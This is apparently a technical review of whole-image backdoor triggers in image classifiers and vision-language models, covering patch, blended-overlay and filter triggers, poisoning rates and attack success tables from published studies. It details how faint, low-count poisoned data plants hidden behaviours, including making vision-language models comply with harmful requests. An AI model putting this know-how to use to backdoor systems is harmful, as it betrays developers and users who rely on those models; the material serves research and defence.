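# Whole-image backdoor triggers: colour filters and transparent overlays in neural networks

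## Backdoors and the three kinds of trigger: patch, overlay and filter

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network and that appears only when an input carries a particular change, called the trigger. An image classifier gives each picture one label from a fixed list. A backdoored classifier labels ordinary pictures about as well as a clean one, but when a picture carries the trigger, it returns a target label that the attacker chose in advance. Some papers call a backdoor a "trojan".

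Early triggers were small patches, such as a coloured square near the edge of the picture. Whole-image triggers change all or nearly all of the pixels. The two main kinds are overlays, which blend a faint second picture into the original, and filters, which shift colours or contrast as a photo app does. The distinction between patches and whole-image triggers matters when checking a model or dataset because much of the early defensive work assumed a small patch, and methods built on that assumption can miss a trigger that covers the whole picture.

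### How a classifier learns a backdoor

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make its predictions match the labels in the training data. It treats wrong labels the same way as correct ones. Suppose someone takes a few hundred pictures of different things, puts the same yellow square on each, and labels them all "speed limit sign". The square is the only thing these pictures share, so the model can fit their labels most easily by associating the square with that label. The untouched pictures, which make up most of the data, keep the model accurate on pictures without the square.

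Patch triggers go back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The paper begins with two networks side by side, one that classifies the image and one that only looks for the trigger and overrides the first when the trigger is present. An attacker who has to deliver a network of an agreed design cannot add the second one, so *BadNets* investigates whether a single ordinary network can do both jobs.

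An experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, used one bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger and tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a different target digit. The backdoored networks missed the target label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. Their error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without a backdoor.

Gu and colleagues then used photographs of US traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The three models classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

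A buyer who tests such a model on held-out pictures will normally see nothing wrong, since those pictures are clean. The three backdoored traffic-sign models averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% on clean images, against 90.0% for the model without a backdoor. But the model with the bomb trigger got only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs right, compared with 88.3% for the model without a backdoor. A class-by-class check would have revealed this drop, but a drop in one class can have many causes besides a backdoor, and the backdoored digit networks lost hardly any accuracy on clean images.

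Retraining did not reliably remove the backdoor either. The team retrained the last layers of a backdoored US model on clean Swedish signs, as a user adapting a downloaded model might. The new model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than an equivalent model without the backdoor. On signs with the trigger, it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the equivalent model.

### Untrusted data and untrusted models

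A defender can meet a backdoor in two situations, and what the defender can do depends heavily on which one it is.

In one situation, the defender trains the model but cannot vouch for all of the training images. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) considered an attacker who knows neither the design of the model nor the rest of the training data, and can only slip in a small number of examples, as one dishonest member of a data-collection team could. In their face-recognition tests, which included the first overlay triggers, between 50 and 115 added pictures among roughly 600,000 were enough for a trigger pattern to work most of the time. The defender has one advantage, which is that the altered images are in the dataset, where a search might find them.

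In the other situation the defender receives a finished model from a contractor, a cloud service or a public repository, and may have no training data to inspect. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *ABS* that many published models come with very few sample images, sometimes one per label, and they designed their scanner (a method that examines a trained model for a backdoor) to work with that few. The attacker also has more options in this situation, and can change the training procedure or edit the weights directly.

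A model can be backdoored even when the victim trains it on clean data and trusted machines. The survey *Deep Learning Backdoors* by Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) describes an attack by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov that hides in the training code, which creates triggered examples during training. Searching the dataset would find nothing, so a defender who has not checked the code should treat the trained model as untrusted.

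Whole-image triggers appear both in attacks that only poison the training data and in attacks that control training. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compares ten attacks and lists five that need only poisoned data, including the standard patch and the standard overlay. The one style-filter attack in the comparison assumes control of training, but a filter does not strictly require it. In *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, which introduced that attack, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) reached success rates of 85% to 99.9% after the data-poisoning step alone. They used their control of training to make the backdoor harder to find.

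Someone who trained a model on suspect data can use tools for suspect data as well as tools for suspect models, but someone who has only the model cannot use the data tools.

### The basic measures

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target label. Careful researchers exclude images that already belong to the target class, since the model should give them that label anyway. Chen and colleagues counted a prediction only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85, a stricter test than most. A strong filter can also make a clean model misclassify images, so a suspect model's ASR is more informative when compared with a clean model's.

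Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The attacker wants it to match that of an honestly trained model. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples the attacker has altered.

Tajalli and colleagues measured all of these for the three kinds of trigger using the same protocol. The figures below are percentages for one network design, ResNet18, on two datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 tiny training photos in ten classes, and Imagenette has ten classes of larger photos, which the team scaled to 80 by 80 pixels. On CIFAR-10, a poisoning rate of 5% means 2,500 altered images, and 0.3% means 150.

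| Trigger | Poisoning rate | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | Imagenette clean accuracy | Imagenette ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.7 | – | 87.7 | – |
| Patch | 5 | 94.5 | 100 | 88.3 | 100 |
| Patch | 0.3 | 94.7 | 100 | 88.1 | 86.7 |
| Overlay | 5 | 94.3 | 99.8 | 88.6 | 98.9 |
| Overlay | 0.3 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 88.6 | 73.5 |
| Style filter | 5 | 95.0 | 100 | 88.7 | 99.5 |
| Style filter | 0.3 | 94.8 | 100 | 88.4 | 99.7 |

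Clean accuracy does not reveal any of the backdoors in this table. The largest loss is 0.4 points, and on Imagenette every backdoored model did slightly better than the clean one. Differences that small mean little, because the team trained each of these models once. When they retrained the patch and overlay models on CIFAR-10 at the 5% rate from other random starting points, accuracy and ASR changed by less than half a point. The overlay's ASR drops the most when few training images are altered. The style filter's ASR hardly drops, but its attacker controls the training process, while the patch and overlay attackers do not, so the table cannot show that filters are easier to learn.

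In all these attacks, the altered images carry false labels. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this the dirty-label setting in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. Even if the trigger is invisible, a person may notice that a picture of a dog is labelled "aeroplane". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only pictures that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged, so a person checking the labels finds no errors.

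Clean-label attacks require more altered images. A model can learn to label a picture of an aeroplane "aeroplane" from its content alone, so the trigger adds little. According to Li and colleagues, an early clean-label attack by Barni and colleagues had to alter more than 30% of the target class to work at all, and more than 40% to work well. Turner and colleagues found that the plain version barely worked below 25%. They got around this by distorting the altered pictures so that their real content was harder to learn, which made the model rely more on the trigger. The size of the target class also limits how many images can be altered. In a dataset with 100 equal classes, an attacker limited to one class can poison at most 1% of the examples.

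### Three formulas and one pixel

A computer stores an image as an array of numbers, usually from 0 (dark) to 255 (bright), with one number per pixel for each of red, green and blue. In this report, x is the original image and x' is the image with the trigger.

A patch trigger follows the formula

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·t

where t is the pattern and m is the mask, an array of values from 0 to 1 that says how much of each pixel the trigger replaces. The multiplication runs pixel by pixel. For a patch, m is 1 inside a small region and 0 everywhere else.

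An overlay trigger, which the literature calls a blended trigger, follows the formula that Chen and colleagues introduced:

x' = (1 − α)·x + α·k

Here k is a pattern the size of the image, and the blend ratio α, between 0 and 1, is the pattern's share of the mixture.

A filter trigger is simply

x' = T(x)

where T is a transformation that computes the new image from the old one. There is no picture to paste or mix in. A very simple T multiplies every value by a number (the gain) and then adds another (the offset).

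In this example, a bright pixel has the value 200 and a darker one has the value 100. The patch has the value 50 and covers only the bright pixel. The overlay has α = 0.2 and a pattern value of 50 at both pixels, and the filter has gain 1.2 and offset −20.

| Trigger | 200 becomes | 100 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Patch over the bright pixel | 50 | 100 (outside the patch) |
| Overlay | 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 50 = 170 | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90 |
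| Filter | 1.2 × 200 − 20 = 220 | 1.2 × 100 − 20 = 100 |

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) write in *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* that a patch replaces the pixels of one region, while an Instagram filter changes the colour value of every pixel. "Every" is a slight overstatement, because this filter stretches contrast around the value 100 and leaves that value unchanged, as the darker pixel shows.

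Patches and overlays are closely related, since setting the mask to 0.2 at every pixel turns the patch formula into the overlay formula. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) therefore classes both as "pixel space" triggers. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 defence that many later ones build on, searches for a mask and pattern of this kind, favouring small masks.

The filter in the example does not fit the mask formula. To multiply the original by 1.2, the mask would have to be −0.2, which is outside its range. Some filters do fit, such as one that multiplies every value by 0.8 and adds 10, which gives the same result as an overlay of plain grey, value 50, at α = 0.2. But many colour filters compute each new colour value from the original red, green and blue values together, as any conversion to black and white must. The mask formula treats each colour separately, so no fixed mask and pattern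 can reproduce these filters for every image.

The kinds of trigger also spread their changes differently. Tajalli and colleagues report the total and largest changes to CIFAR-10 images, which each consist of 3,072 numbers. Converted to a scale from 0 to 255, their figures show that the patch changes each number by about 1 on average, but the most affected one by about 207. The overlay changes each number by about 19 on average, and none by much more than 49. The style filter makes the largest total change, with an average of about 40 and a maximum of about 125. The overlay would therefore pass a check for extreme pixels more easily than the patch, while the patch would more easily pass a check on the total change.

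### What "feature-space" means

Papers and tools often call filter triggers "feature-space" triggers. The term has several meanings, so a claim that a scanner handles feature-space backdoors is hard to judge without knowing which meaning the scanner's makers intended.

Liu and colleagues place a trigger in the feature space when the change to the pixels is not fixed and varies with the input. Their examples are two Instagram filters, Nashville and Gotham. The filter in the pixel example also fits this definition, since it adds 20 to one pixel and nothing to the other. Even a patch alters a bright pixel by a different amount than a dark one, so by a "fixed" change they evidently mean a fixed pattern.

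Cheng and colleagues formally define a feature-space attack as one in which the difference between the triggered image and the original is not constant. Read literally, this covers nearly every trigger. A patch of value 50 lowers a pixel of 200 by 150 and a pixel of 100 by 50. The overlay lowers them by 30 and by 10. The only exception would be a pattern that adds the same amount to a given pixel in every image, and even then the difference would vary wherever a value hits 0 or 255. Cheng and colleagues accept this and count existing pixel-space attacks as feature-space attacks. Their own trigger differs from those attacks because a generative network produces it, redrawing each picture in the style of a sunset photograph.

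Wang and colleagues use "feature-space" more narrowly than Liu and colleagues, who apply it to filters. They put Instagram filters in a separate "signal space", and their example of a feature-space attack is one that slightly warps the picture's geometry.

These definitions all describe changes to the image, but Xu and colleagues use "feature-space attack" to mean an attempt to hide the backdoor inside the model. As a network processes an image, its layers produce intermediate numbers called activations. In most backdoored models, the activations for triggered images form a group separate from those for clean images, and some defences look for that group. An attacker who controls training can add a penalty that brings the two groups closer together. An attacker who can only poison the data can include some triggered images with correct labels, which weakens the association between the trigger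 and the target class. The trigger in such an attack may be an ordinary patch or overlay.

The two senses can conflict. Tajalli and colleagues treat the image, the activations and the weights as three views of one backdoor, and they ranked ten attacks by how visible each was in each view, on a scale where 0 marks the smallest trace. The sunset-style attack of Cheng and colleagues, which has "deep feature space" in its name, scored 0.87 in the activations, the second highest of the ten. A standard overlay scored 0.59, and an overlay attack designed to blur the activations scored 0.34. That last score may be low partly because the attack often failed. Its ASR was only 53.9% on CIFAR-10 at the 5% poisoning rate, and a backdoor that the model has barely learned leaves little trace.

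## Overlay triggers: pattern, transparency and number of altered images

An attacker building an overlay trigger must choose a picture to blend in, a blend ratio, and a number of training images to alter. Chen and colleagues varied all three in their 2017 face-recognition experiments, and their results show how far one choice can make up for another.

### The face-recognition experiments

The team took frames from YouTube videos and kept only people with at least 100 images, which left about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They split these into separate sets for training, for making altered images and for testing, so the simulated attacker never saw the real training data. Their main network was DeepID, a nine-layer face recogniser that they trained from scratch. Without a backdoor, it identified 97.83% of the test faces correctly.

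They tried two patterns, a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise. For each attack, they blended the pattern into randomly chosen faces, labelled them all as one target person, and added them to the training data. To measure the ASR, they blended the pattern into every face in the dataset and counted how often DeepID named the target person with a probability above 0.85.

The table gives a selection of the results. ASRs are percentages, and a dash marks a combination that the team did not report.

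| Pattern | Ratio in training | Altered images | ASR at use ratio 0.1 | ASR at use ratio 0.2 | ASR at use ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 37.3 | 83.0 | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 577 | 93.0 | 99.9 | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 115 | 24.2 | 75.4 | – |
| Noise | 0.1 | 115 | 3.4 | 38.5 | 68.9 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 115 | 1.8 | 53.7 | 97.4 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 1,154 | 14.2 | 93.2 | 100 |

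The odd-looking image counts are round percentages of the 115,470 images used in one pass through DeepID's training data, for which the team drew 90 images per person. Of that total, 115 images is 0.1% and 1,154 is 1%. The 115 images are only about 0.02% of the whole dataset, but they can be a large share of the target label's images because they are all assigned to one person. The average person had about 470 images before the split, so 115 additions would make up at least a fifth of an average person's training images.

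Clean accuracy stayed above 97% with up to 577 altered images. The lowest accuracy was 95.59%, with 1,154 Hello Kitty images at a ratio of 0.02. Blending in patterns other than the planted one never produced the target label, even without the 0.85 threshold. Someone who tests a suspect model by blending in pictures will probably learn nothing unless they happen to pick one close to the attacker's.

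### Why the overlay can be fainter in training

The overlay formula changes each pixel value by α·(k − x), the blend ratio times the difference between the pattern and the original. Raising α from 0.02 to 0.2 makes every change ten times as large but does not alter how the changes are distributed across the image. In the earlier example, an overlay at 0.2 darkened a pixel from 200 to 170. At 0.02, the same overlay would darken it only to 197, and no value on the scale from 0 to 255 could change by more than about 5.

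A network that has learned to associate a faint overlay pattern with a label will usually respond more strongly to a bolder version. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the ASR rose in every setting as the blend ratio in the test images increased. The poisoned networks always gave the target label when shown the bare pattern, which is equivalent to a ratio of 1. An attacker can therefore keep the pattern faint in the training data, where someone might look for it, and make it stronger when using the backdoor.

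A defender who catches a triggered input with a visible cartoon across it may still miss the altered images when searching the training data. Those images may carry the same cartoon at a tenth of the strength, so a person scrolling through them would probably see ordinary faces. In these experiments, the false names attached to the faces would be a better clue than how the images look.

The same ratio can also be more noticeable with one pattern than with another. Chen and colleagues report that Hello Kitty at 0.2 is clearly visible, like a watermark, while noise at 0.2 is still hard to notice. But the noise had to be stronger to work. With 115 images, it exceeded 90% only when they trained at 0.2 and used it at 0.5.

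A stronger overlay in training does not always make a better trigger. When the team used the noise at 0.1, networks trained on noise at 0.1 had higher ASRs than those trained on noise at 0.2, for all four image counts. With 1,154 images, the ASRs were 44.9% and 14.2%, respectively. Training on the fainter noise seems to have made the network more sensitive to faint noise. Hello Kitty showed no consistent difference between training ratios of 0.02 and 0.05.

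### How many images an overlay needs

Chen and colleagues, whom later papers sometimes cite for a backdoor that needs only about 50 altered images, got that result with glasses-shaped patterns, which cover only part of the face. With 57 altered images, medium-sized glasses reached an ASR of about 90%. For whole-image overlays on DeepID, the smallest number of altered images the team reports is 115, which gave ASRs between 69% and 97% at the highest use ratio tested for each pattern.

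They also report an attack that needed only five images, all copies of one person's photo with slight random noise. They labelled the copies as someone else and added them to the training data. DeepID then misidentified the original photo, and new noisy copies of it, in all ten trials. Unlike an overlay, which works on any face, this method lets an attacker pass off only that photo as the target person.

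In another experiment, Chen and colleagues blended glasses in at a ratio of 0.2 during training and used them fully opaque afterwards. With 57 altered images, medium purple sunglasses exceeded 90%, but large black-framed glasses reached only 7.25%. They suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover more of the face. But area cannot be the only factor, because whole-image overlays fell short of 90% in most of the tests with 115 images, and the sunglasses had the advantage of being opaque in use.

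### A pretrained network and a real camera

Many developers start from a network that someone else has trained on clean data. Chen and colleagues tested whether this protects them, using VGG-Face, a 38-layer network trained on 2.6 million images of celebrities. They trained only the last layer on the poisoned faces and left the other 37 unchanged.

Hello Kitty became much harder to plant. With a ratio of 0.05 in training and 0.2 in use, it took 1,154 altered images to reach an ASR of 92.7%, whereas DeepID had reached 95.7% with 230. Noise became easier to plant, since 11 altered images were enough for 99.9% with a ratio of 0.2 in training and 0.5 in use, whereas DeepID had needed 115 to reach 97.4%. The two patterns were used at different strengths, so the choice of picture alone does not explain the gap between them. Still, a defender does not know which pattern an attacker will choose,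 and so cannot rely on clean pretraining to stop the attack.

Chen and colleagues concede that whole-image overlays have limited practical use, because an attacker may be unable to alter the entire image in the real world, especially when triggering the backdoor. Someone standing in front of a door camera can put on glasses but cannot blend a cartoon into the whole frame. The team therefore turned to glasses, and later photographed five friends wearing real pairs. With sunglasses, two of the five reached 100% after 40 altered images were added to the training data. Overlays are a more realistic threat where the attacker supplies the image file, as with uploads to a website.

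### Patterns too faint to see

A Hello Kitty overlay at a ratio of 0.2 may go unnoticed in the training data, but anyone who looks at the triggered input can see it. In *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) tried to make triggers that people would not notice in either place.

Their simpler trigger is a fixed grid that adds the same small amount to one pixel in each small block of the image. With two-by-two-pixel blocks, a quarter of the pixels change. In most of the tests, the amount was 10 out of 255. Their other trigger is also a faint pattern, but they used a trained model to compute it so that it pushes images of one class towards the target class.

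They tested both on German traffic signs, using five pairs of classes, such as "no entry" signs that the attack should make the model read as "ahead only". The results depended heavily on what the attacker could access. The table gives average ASRs, in percent, for attacks that altered the data before training.

| Trigger | Attacker has the training data | 4,000 altered images | 8,000 altered images | 10,000 altered images |
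|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | No | 22.0 | 54.5 | 50.9 |
| Fixed grid | Yes | 72.1 | 93.2 | 88.2 |
| Computed pattern | No | 88.1 | 89.1 | 91.6 |
| Computed pattern | Yes | 94.8 | 97.2 | 97.6 |

These attacks altered between 1.7% and 4.7% of the training images, far more than the 0.02% in the face experiments. The gap probably comes from how strong the trigger is in use. Chen and colleagues increased the overlay to a ratio of 0.2 in use, which can change a value by up to 51, while Liao and colleagues kept theirs at 10. An attacker who also wants the trigger to stay hidden in use therefore seems to need many more altered images. Faintness in training cannot explain the gap, because Hello Kitty at a ratio of 0.02 changes each value by at most 5, half as much as the grid does. The datasets and networks also differ, which may account for part of the gap.

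Plain images are easier to attack. Liao and colleagues achieved an ASR close to 100% on handwritten digits by raising the grid pixels by only 1 in ten training images. They attributed this to the digits' simple shapes and clean backgrounds. On CIFAR-10's photos, both triggers achieved an ASR above 98%, but this required ten altered images for every training batch of 128.

Automatic comparison with the original images is unlikely to flag these changes. The team compared perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that software uses to match near-identical pictures, and found that those of images with the grid were 99.5% similar to those of the originals.

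Liao and colleagues also blurred the test images, which cut the computed pattern's ASR by 34.6% but barely affected the grid's. This is surprising, because a blur over five by five pixels should wipe out such a fine grid. Only a slight brightening of the whole image, by about 2.5 on average, would remain, and the network may have been relying on that. If so, the grid worked partly as a very weak brightness filter, but they did not test this explanation.

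### Models that write text about images

A vision-language model takes an image and a question or instruction, and writes a text answer. An image encoder turns the image into numbers, a small adapter converts these into a form a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Developers usually adapt such a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of images, questions and answers. An attacker who poisons these examples chooses a target text or behaviour, such as a refusal to answer, instead of a target label.

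Researchers still test these models with Chen and colleagues' Hello Kitty cartoon. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) and *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) all blend it into images at a ratio of 0.2, and *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same picture. A shared trigger makes results easier to compare, but the VGG-Face experiment suggests that the results may not hold for other pictures.

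The benchmark *BackdoorVLM* compares triggers for five kinds of target behaviour. Its researchers fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, on 20,000 clean examples and about 200 altered ones, a poisoning rate of about 1%. They left the image encoder unchanged, and repeated the LLaVA tests at a rate of about 5%. The patch was a small square of noise. The figures are ASRs in percent.

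| Target behaviour | LLaVA, overlay, 1% | Qwen, overlay, 1% | LLaVA, patch, 1% | LLaVA, overlay, 5% | LLaVA, patch, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a fixed refusal | 97.3 | 64.3 | 0.0 | 99.4 | 99.0 |
| Adds a fixed sentence to the answer | 93.5 | 29.9 | 0.0 | 97.3 | 98.3 |
| Complies with harmful requests | 95.4 | 69.0 | 32.3 | 96.4 | 99.7 |
| Calls a car a banana | 70.2 | 36.3 | 17.1 | 77.8 | 71.7 |
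| Describes the Mona Lisa instead of the image | 93.8 | 72.2 | 0.6 | 98.1 | 65.4 |

At 1%, the overlay worked well on LLaVA and the patch mostly failed. The patch-backdoored model complied with 32.3% of harmful requests when the trigger was present, little more than the 26.1% it complied with when the trigger was absent. LLaVA's scores on clean questions were almost the same with every image trigger, so ordinary use would not reveal the overlay.

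The researchers suggest that large changes to an image are easier to learn than small patches, but their results show that size alone is not enough. A pattern of smooth waves across the whole image also failed at 1% on most targets, though it mostly worked at 5%. The patch was also at a disadvantage because they put it in a different place in each image, while the overlay stayed the same. The comparison therefore does not prove that overlays work better than patches in general.

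The overlay was much less reliable on Qwen2.5-VL, and the benchmark does not explain why. A higher poisoning rate may be enough to attack such models. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, used a fainter Hello Kitty, at a ratio of 0.1, on LLaVA-1.5 and the newer Qwen3-VL. They fine-tuned only the adapter, on 3,000 examples, and normally altered 10% of them. Before any defence, the models wrote the attacker's phrase for 96% to 99% of triggered images in both captioning and question answering.

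For question answering on LLaVA, Yang and colleagues had to raise the poisoning rate to 30% to get a strong attack. The resulting model scored 67.8 on clean questions, compared with 76.9 for the model with a patch trigger at a 10% poisoning rate. A drop that large could alert a buyer who knows what score to expect.

Overlays also worked on other models. In the captioning tests of *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025), an overlay reached an ASR of 100% on BLIP-2 with three datasets, while a patch reached between 71% and 95%. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) reports ASRs of 98% to 100% for question answering on LlamaVision at a poisoning rate of 5%. That overlay was a picture of a bomb at a ratio of 0.4, much stronger than the others.

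An attacker may not know what kind of images the finished model will receive. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, tested this case by redrawing the fine-tuning images in an expressionist or a realist style and then testing the model, OpenFlamingo, on ordinary photos. The mismatch did not protect the model against the overlay, which still succeeded 97% to 99% of the time, while the patch's success rate fell to between 8% and 23%.

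The number of altered images has stayed fairly similar since 2017. Chen and colleagues used between 115 and 1,154 in most of their overlay tests, *BackdoorVLM* used about 200 at its lower poisoning rate, and Yang and colleagues used about 300 in most cases. Poisoning rates are higher in the newer work largely because fine-tuning datasets are much smaller. A defender who fine-tunes on a few thousand examples should not assume that a small dataset is safer, since a few hundred bad examples would make up a large share of it.

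Training with one ratio and attacking with another is less well tested on these models. *BackdoorVLM* and Yang and colleagues each give a single ratio for their overlay, so their results don't show whether a vision-language model could learn the trigger at a ratio as low as 0.02 and then respond to a stronger overlay. Until someone tests this, it would be unwise to assume that the overlay in a poisoned fine-tuning set will be visible.

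Overlays that imitate natural effects have been less effective. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, added faint reflections of objects such as cars and birds to driving scenes. Such reflections could in principle get around the problem of altering a whole camera image. The attack was meant to make the models begin with a long, irrelevant passage that would delay the answer. With 10% of the training images altered, the ASR ranged from 0% to 46%.

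Several features of that test made the trigger harder to learn. The reflection varied in strength from 0.1 to 0.3 and appeared in only one of the model's six camera views. The success rate also depended on the target text. On the smaller of the two models, a car reflection produced a fake update notice 45.8% of the time but a promise of a funny story only 4.5%. The team added the reflections digitally, so the results do not show whether a real reflection on a windscreen would work.

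Near-invisible patterns have also worked poorly on complex images. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) reports that noise limited to 8 out of 255 failed as a trigger in a vision-language model because the image background masked it. This fits with Liao and colleagues' finding that faint grids work best on plain images. But the 2026 attack is unusually demanding, because the model has to describe whatever picture the trigger contains, including pictures it has never seen. A fixed pattern of the same strength might still work, because the model would only have to detect it.

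## Filter and style triggers: from Instagram filters to generated styles

A filter recolours an image, and some newer triggers use a neural network to redraw it completely. An attacker can plant a backdoor with either kind of trigger by poisoning training data, as with overlays, but it is harder to measure how well the attack works because clean models also misclassify many filtered images.

### What the Nashville and Gotham filters do to pixels

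Liu and colleagues, who built the ABS scanner, tested it on models they had backdoored with two Instagram filters. Nashville makes a picture yellowish and raises its contrast, in the style of a 1980s fashion photo. Gotham turns a picture black and white, with high contrast and a bluish tone.

The real filters involve several steps, but a simplified version shows why they are hard to undo. Suppose a Nashville-like filter moves every value away from 128 by a factor of 1.2 and then subtracts 20 from the blue. A light grey pixel with red, green and blue values of (200, 200, 200) becomes about (214, 214, 194), and a dark grey pixel of (60, 60, 60) becomes about (46, 46, 26). The filter raises the light pixel's red value by 14 and lowers the dark pixel's by 14, so subtracting 14 from every red value would correct the light pixel but make the error in the dark one worse. A pixel-by-pixel correction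 worked out from one photo would not fit another either, because the light and dark areas are in different places.

A defender who knows an overlay's pattern k and blend ratio α can recover the original image, apart from rounding, by subtracting α·k from the triggered image and dividing by 1 − α. The Nashville-like filter has no overlay pattern to subtract, but a defender who knew its formula could reverse it, except where a value had reached 0 or 255.

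The Gotham filter cannot be reversed, even by someone who knows its formula. Suppose its first step replaces each pixel's three colour values with their average. An orange pixel of (200, 100, 60) and a blue one of (60, 100, 200) both average 120, so they turn the same grey and the filtered picture doesn't show which was which. Some versions of the filter also sharpen the picture, which makes each new value depend on the neighbouring pixels.

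Unlike a faint overlay, both filters are easy to see. A Gotham picture, for example, is black and white. But people often edit photos this way, so a filtered picture does not look like an attack.

### Planting a filter through the training data

Liu and colleagues used data poisoning to plant the filters as triggers. They kept the unfiltered originals in the training data under their correct labels, so only the filter distinguished the filtered images from the originals.

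They used CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of about 35,000 German traffic-sign images in 43 classes. For each filter and network design, they trained three models, one each at poisoning rates of 1%, 9% and 50%. They also trained one model per filter on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photos in 1,000 classes. The table gives ASRs in percent and the change in clean accuracy in percentage points. The CIFAR-10 and GTSRB figures are averages over the three poisoning rates.

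| Dataset and network | Nashville ASR | Change in clean accuracy | Gotham ASR | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 100 | −0.9 | 100 | −0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 100 | +0.4 | 100 | +0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 99.7 | +0.1 | 100 | +0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 99.9 | +0.3 | 100 | +0.4 |
| GTSRB, NiN | 98.7 | +2.0 | 99.7 | +1.5 |
| GTSRB, VGG | 99.7 | −4.6 | 99.8 | −4.2 |
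| GTSRB, ResNet110 | 99.3 | −3.9 | 99.3 | −1.2 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 93.8 | −1.7 | 98.3 | −1.0 |

The averages don't show how well the filters worked at a 1% poisoning rate, the result that matters most to a defender, but they do set a lower limit. The lowest average on the two smaller datasets is 98.7%, and no model can exceed 100%, so the worst of the three models in that average must have reached at least about 96%. On CIFAR-10, a poisoning rate of 1% means 500 filtered images.

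The ImageNet figures come from an easier test, in which an attack succeeds if the target label is among the model's five most likely answers. Clean accuracy is also a top-five figure. Patches scored between 90.5% and 99.8% on this test, so the filters did about as well.

Clean accuracy is an unreliable warning sign here. Two of the GTSRB networks lost up to 4.6 points, which a careful buyer might notice, but the third gained accuracy. Some of the loss may come from the models trained with half of their data altered, which few real attackers could achieve.

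### A filter is harder to fit into a finished model

An attacker who can write to a model's files does not need to tamper with the training data. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, studied an attack that overwrites a small part of a finished network. They tried several triggers on the same ImageNet model, including a modified Gotham filter. The attacker can make the planted part respond more or less readily, so the paper reports results for eight settings with the filter, three of which appear below. Top-5 accuracy is the five-answer measure that Liu and colleagues used for ImageNet. All figures are percentages.

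| Trigger | ASR | Clean accuracy | Top-5 clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1 | 73.4 | 91.5 |
| Patch | 99.9 | 72.6 | 91.2 |
| Hello Kitty overlay, ratio 0.2 | 99.2 | 72.5 | 91.2 |
| Gotham-like filter, highest ASR | 92.4 | 63.0 | 89.9 |
| Gotham-like filter, middle setting | 67.8 | 67.7 | 89.9 |
| Gotham-like filter, lowest ASR | 18.0 | 70.2 | 90.1 |

The patch and the overlay lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. The filter lowered it by more than ten points at its most effective setting, and by three points at a setting where it worked on fewer than one image in five. Qi and colleagues explain that the small planted part of the network could not reliably distinguish filtered photos from ordinary ones, so it also responded to some photos without the filter.

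This is consistent with the near-perfect results from data poisoning, where the whole network could be trained to recognise the filter. It suggests that recognising a filter takes more of a network's capacity than recognising a patch or a fixed overlay, at least for this version of Gotham on this one model. A defender could also notice the attack from the drop in clean accuracy, but only by checking top-1 accuracy, because top-5 accuracy fell by less than two points.

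### Why the attack success rate needs a baseline

Before planting any backdoor, Cheng and colleagues, who built the sunset-style attack, ran altered images through nine models, using 200 test images for each. The table gives the percentage of these images that the models labelled correctly.

| Dataset and network | Untouched images | Instagram filter | Sunset style |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 91.4 | 35 | 55 |
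| CIFAR-10, VGG | 92.5 | 31 | 61 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 91.8 | 30 | 58 |
| GTSRB, NiN | 96.3 | 16 | 58 |
| GTSRB, VGG | 97.3 | 35 | 88 |
| GTSRB, ResNet32 | 96.7 | 42 | 79 |
| VGG-Face, VGG | 83.1 | 56 | 81 |
| VGG-Face, ResNet50 | 81.9 | 64 | 74 |
| ImageNet, ResNet101 | 91.2 | 68 | 65 |

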